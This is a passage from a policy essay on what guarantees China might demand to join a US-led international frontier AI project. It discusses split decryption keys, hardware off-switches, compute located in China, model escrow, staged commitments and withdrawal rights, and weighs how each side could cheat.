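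The only guarantee in Forethought's plan is about sovereignty. The leader would prefer this kind because it could keep its advantage. But a laggard that accepted it might discover years later that the leader had invented a weapon the guarantee didn't cover, and by then the laggard would be too weak to demand anything else. It therefore has reason to ask for a balance-of-power guarantee while it can still bargain.

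#### If the US seizes the model

Secret sharing can split the key to the encrypted weights between two governments so that neither can decrypt them alone. In the simplest form, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government knows one other point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key because any number of lines can pass through it, but two points determine the line and so the key. With curves instead of lines, the same method works for more governments.

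A piece of the key protects China only if the other holders can't open the lock without it. If China joined the nine founders as a tenth holder, with one piece each and seven needed to open the lock, the founders could open it without China. If China had four pieces, each founder had one and the lock needed ten, opening it would take China and at least six founders.

The US could wait until the members had unlocked the weights to run the model, then copy them from the chips. Special chips can keep weights encrypted almost everywhere else, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights. It proposes a single device built only to protect them. Inspectors could also test a random sample of chips for tampering. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of detecting tampering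 if 1,000 chips had been altered, but only a 0.1% chance if one had, and one altered chip might be enough to steal a model.

China could instead hold part of the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes ways to divide a model's weights so that the model runs only if all the holders agree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that one monitored data centre could perform a small but essential part of the computation, such as one layer of the model. If that centre were in China, every answer would have to pass through it. But the US could try to train a replacement for China's layer, which would probably cost much less than training the whole model again.

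Either version would prevent the US from using the model in an emergency without asking Beijing. China could also withhold its part to get its way in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. Sending every computation through China would also make the model slower.

Bostrom describes a shutdown switch in which each participating country regularly sends a coded message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With ten countries and a minimum of seven messages, any four could stop the computers by withholding theirs. To stop them alone, China would need a special rule, such as one making its message mandatory.

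*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a mutual off switch, which would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI compute. The hope is that nobody would normally use it, but that a lagging state could threaten to use it to make the leader slow down or share technology. The US might defeat the switch by secretly making chips without it, or by copying the model weights to computers outside the system before breaking the agreement. Building enough new chips would take time, which would give China some warning.

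A switch could also fail, or a hacker could find a way to use it. The US would be accepting a deliberate weakness in computers that its economy and armed forces might depend on. China would have the same worry about a switch in its own computers, as its suspicion of Nvidia's chips suggests.

Every chip could carry two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs disagree. Each bloc could then trust the chip without trusting the other's processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security hardware whose rules a group of states could set together, but cautions that early versions may have to compromise on security. China would be taking a risk if it closed its programme in exchange for guarantees that depended on those early versions.

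#### If the US cuts off access

Split keys and switches let China stop the US from using the model but don't ensure that China can use it. China would need computers, a working copy of the model, or both to protect itself against a cut-off.

**Compute in China.** The project could put some of its data centres on Chinese territory, with Chinese operators. China could seize them if the US broke the agreement, which might discourage the US from doing so. Secure chips could also carry a permanent permission to run models members had already approved, so no later vote could turn them off.

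The US could still stop supplying new chips, repairs and models. If the rest of the project doubled its compute every year and the Chinese centres received nothing, their size relative to the rest would fall to an eighth of what it was in three years. Chinese centres would therefore give China time to restart its own programme, but not a lasting place at the frontier.

This guarantee would be politically difficult in Washington. American export controls exist largely to keep such chips out of China, and Chinese engineers with physical access to them would have the best chance of extracting the model's weights. The US could reduce this risk by sending only chips for running models and keeping the largest training clusters outside China.

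Members could instead have a right to a fixed amount of the project's compute, wherever it is located. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led project among allies that would pass on its chips after training a frontier model. Licensed organisations in each member country could buy or receive the chips, adapt the model and offer it to local users. The same arrangement could work for China, although it isn't an ally.

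China should ask for a percentage of the project's compute rather than a fixed number of chips. If it received 20 of the project's 100 units and the project then grew tenfold, its share would fall from 20% to 2%. Even with a percentage, the US could evade the guarantee by building data centres that didn't officially belong to the project, or by giving China the slowest machines. To prevent this, the treaty would need to base China's share on the useful output of all large data centres in member countries. If the US honoured the guarantee, it would lose as much compute as China gained, because a chip running China's copies of a model can't also run American ones.

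A trusted third party could hold a copy of each new model and give it to China if the US cut off access, much as an escrow agent in business holds money or documents for two parties and releases them under agreed conditions. Chips could even be designed not to run a new model until the third party had confirmed that it had a copy.

The obvious way for the US to cheat would be to deposit a weaker model. The agent could check by sending the same random questions to the deposited copy and the working one, but it couldn't test a model it didn't know existed. The US could also put pressure on the agent or stop making deposits. Few institutions would have both governments' trust and be able to protect such a valuable file from spies.

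A safer variant is to load each model onto secure chips in China from the start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a way to share a model so that the sender can't take it back. The receiver can use the model privately but can't extract the weights or remove the safeguards. If the hardware worked, the US could no longer cut off China's access, but it wouldn't be giving China a model it could modify. China also couldn't use the copy to train a successor, so the copy would be worth less to it than an unrestricted one.

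#### If China becomes weaker after joining

China could close its programme in stages, each one after the US had delivered something. For example, it might halve the size of its largest permitted training run when data centres opened on its territory, and stop frontier training only when it had an irrevocable copy of the project's latest model. In the earlier test based on Powell's work, stopping all at once shifted about three times the 12 points of power that a deal could safely allow. Four equal stages would shift about nine points each, which is within that limit.

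The US could defeat this plan by keeping its word until a sudden advance made the remaining stages irrelevant. Smaller steps wouldn't help much if AI began to improve itself in a matter of weeks. The plan would also leave the US with a serious competitor until the stages were complete, so the US couldn't slow down as freely as Forethought wants.

**Planned renegotiation.** A date for new talks helps China only if it will still have bargaining power by then. Talks before AGI, perhaps when a training run first passed a certain size, would suit it better than Forethought's deadline of five years after AGI. The US could stall, because the old terms would remain in force until the two sides agreed on new ones. China should therefore insist on a default that the US dislikes, such as ending all limits on Chinese training if there is no agreement by a certain date.

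Hardware could help enforce the deadline. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme in which each set of rules on the chips expires after about three months. Every major state or bloc must approve new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones. This keeps a single state from extracting concessions by threatening to let the rules lapse, but it would also let the US and its friends postpone a renegotiation indefinitely. China would want a limit on how often the rules could be extended.

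The US would lose the chance to make favourable terms permanent. It might accept this more easily if new talks also let it respond to Chinese cheating or an unexpected danger.

A useful withdrawal clause would let China leave with the latest shared weights, the training code, its own scientists and a share of the chips. The scientists could matter most, because a model's weights don't contain the practical knowledge of how to build the next one.

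In the bargaining example, no deal was possible once the chance of betrayal reached about 33%. If a betrayed laggard could leave with 20 points instead of 5, a deal would remain possible until that chance reached about 56%. If it could recover all 29.6 points it expected from going alone, the risk of betrayal would no longer raise the share it needed. Few guarantees could achieve that, because China would have lost time even if it got everything back.

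The US could hide its best methods, keep Chinese staff away from important work or delay the handover until it no longer mattered. Regular transfers during membership would be safer for China than one large transfer at the end. The US would risk China joining, collecting the technology and leaving. A notice period, or a rule that China can take only models older than six months, would reduce this risk but make the right to take the technology less valuable to China.

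### Which packages are still junior

China could get a good deal of protection and still be a junior member.

| Package | Can China block major decisions? | Could China still use a frontier model if the US broke the deal? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% of votes on Forethought's terms | Only with help | No | Junior |
| The same, with an 80% threshold | Yes | No | Junior |
| The same, with secure copies and compute in China | Yes | Yes, for a time | Junior |
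| 20% of an American company | No | Only its own models | Junior investor |
| Equal laboratory with compute split equally | If control is equal too | If its half is in China | Equal |

If major decisions required 80% of the votes, China could block them with 23%, just as the US could. It would still be junior because the US would make ordinary decisions alone, including some that affect China's position, such as which chips to buy and when to repair a data centre. With only a veto, China would also have no working model if the US took over the computers.

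Adding secure copies and compute in China would protect it against much more. China would still have fewer votes and chips than the US and couldn't freely modify the model, but an American betrayal would no longer leave it with nothing. Of the junior packages in the table, this one is closest to the terms China accepted in the past, when it kept knowledge and equipment that its partner couldn't take back. If duties were also staged, China could see whether the US delivered before stopping its own largest training runs.

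China would no longer be a junior partner if it also had equal compute and a veto over ordinary decisions. The project would then be close to Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, whatever percentages the treaty set. Conversely, if an equal laboratory's chips, weights and training staff were all in the US, China would have half the votes but be no more secure than a junior partner.

Under the protected junior package, the US would give up fewer votes and less profit than under equality, but it would not necessarily take on less security risk. Washington would have to send advanced chips to its main rival and trust new hardware to keep the weights from being stolen. If it refused, it could instead ask less of China and let it keep a limited frontier programme under inspection. China would then need fewer guarantees, but the project would have a smaller lead and less freedom to slow down.
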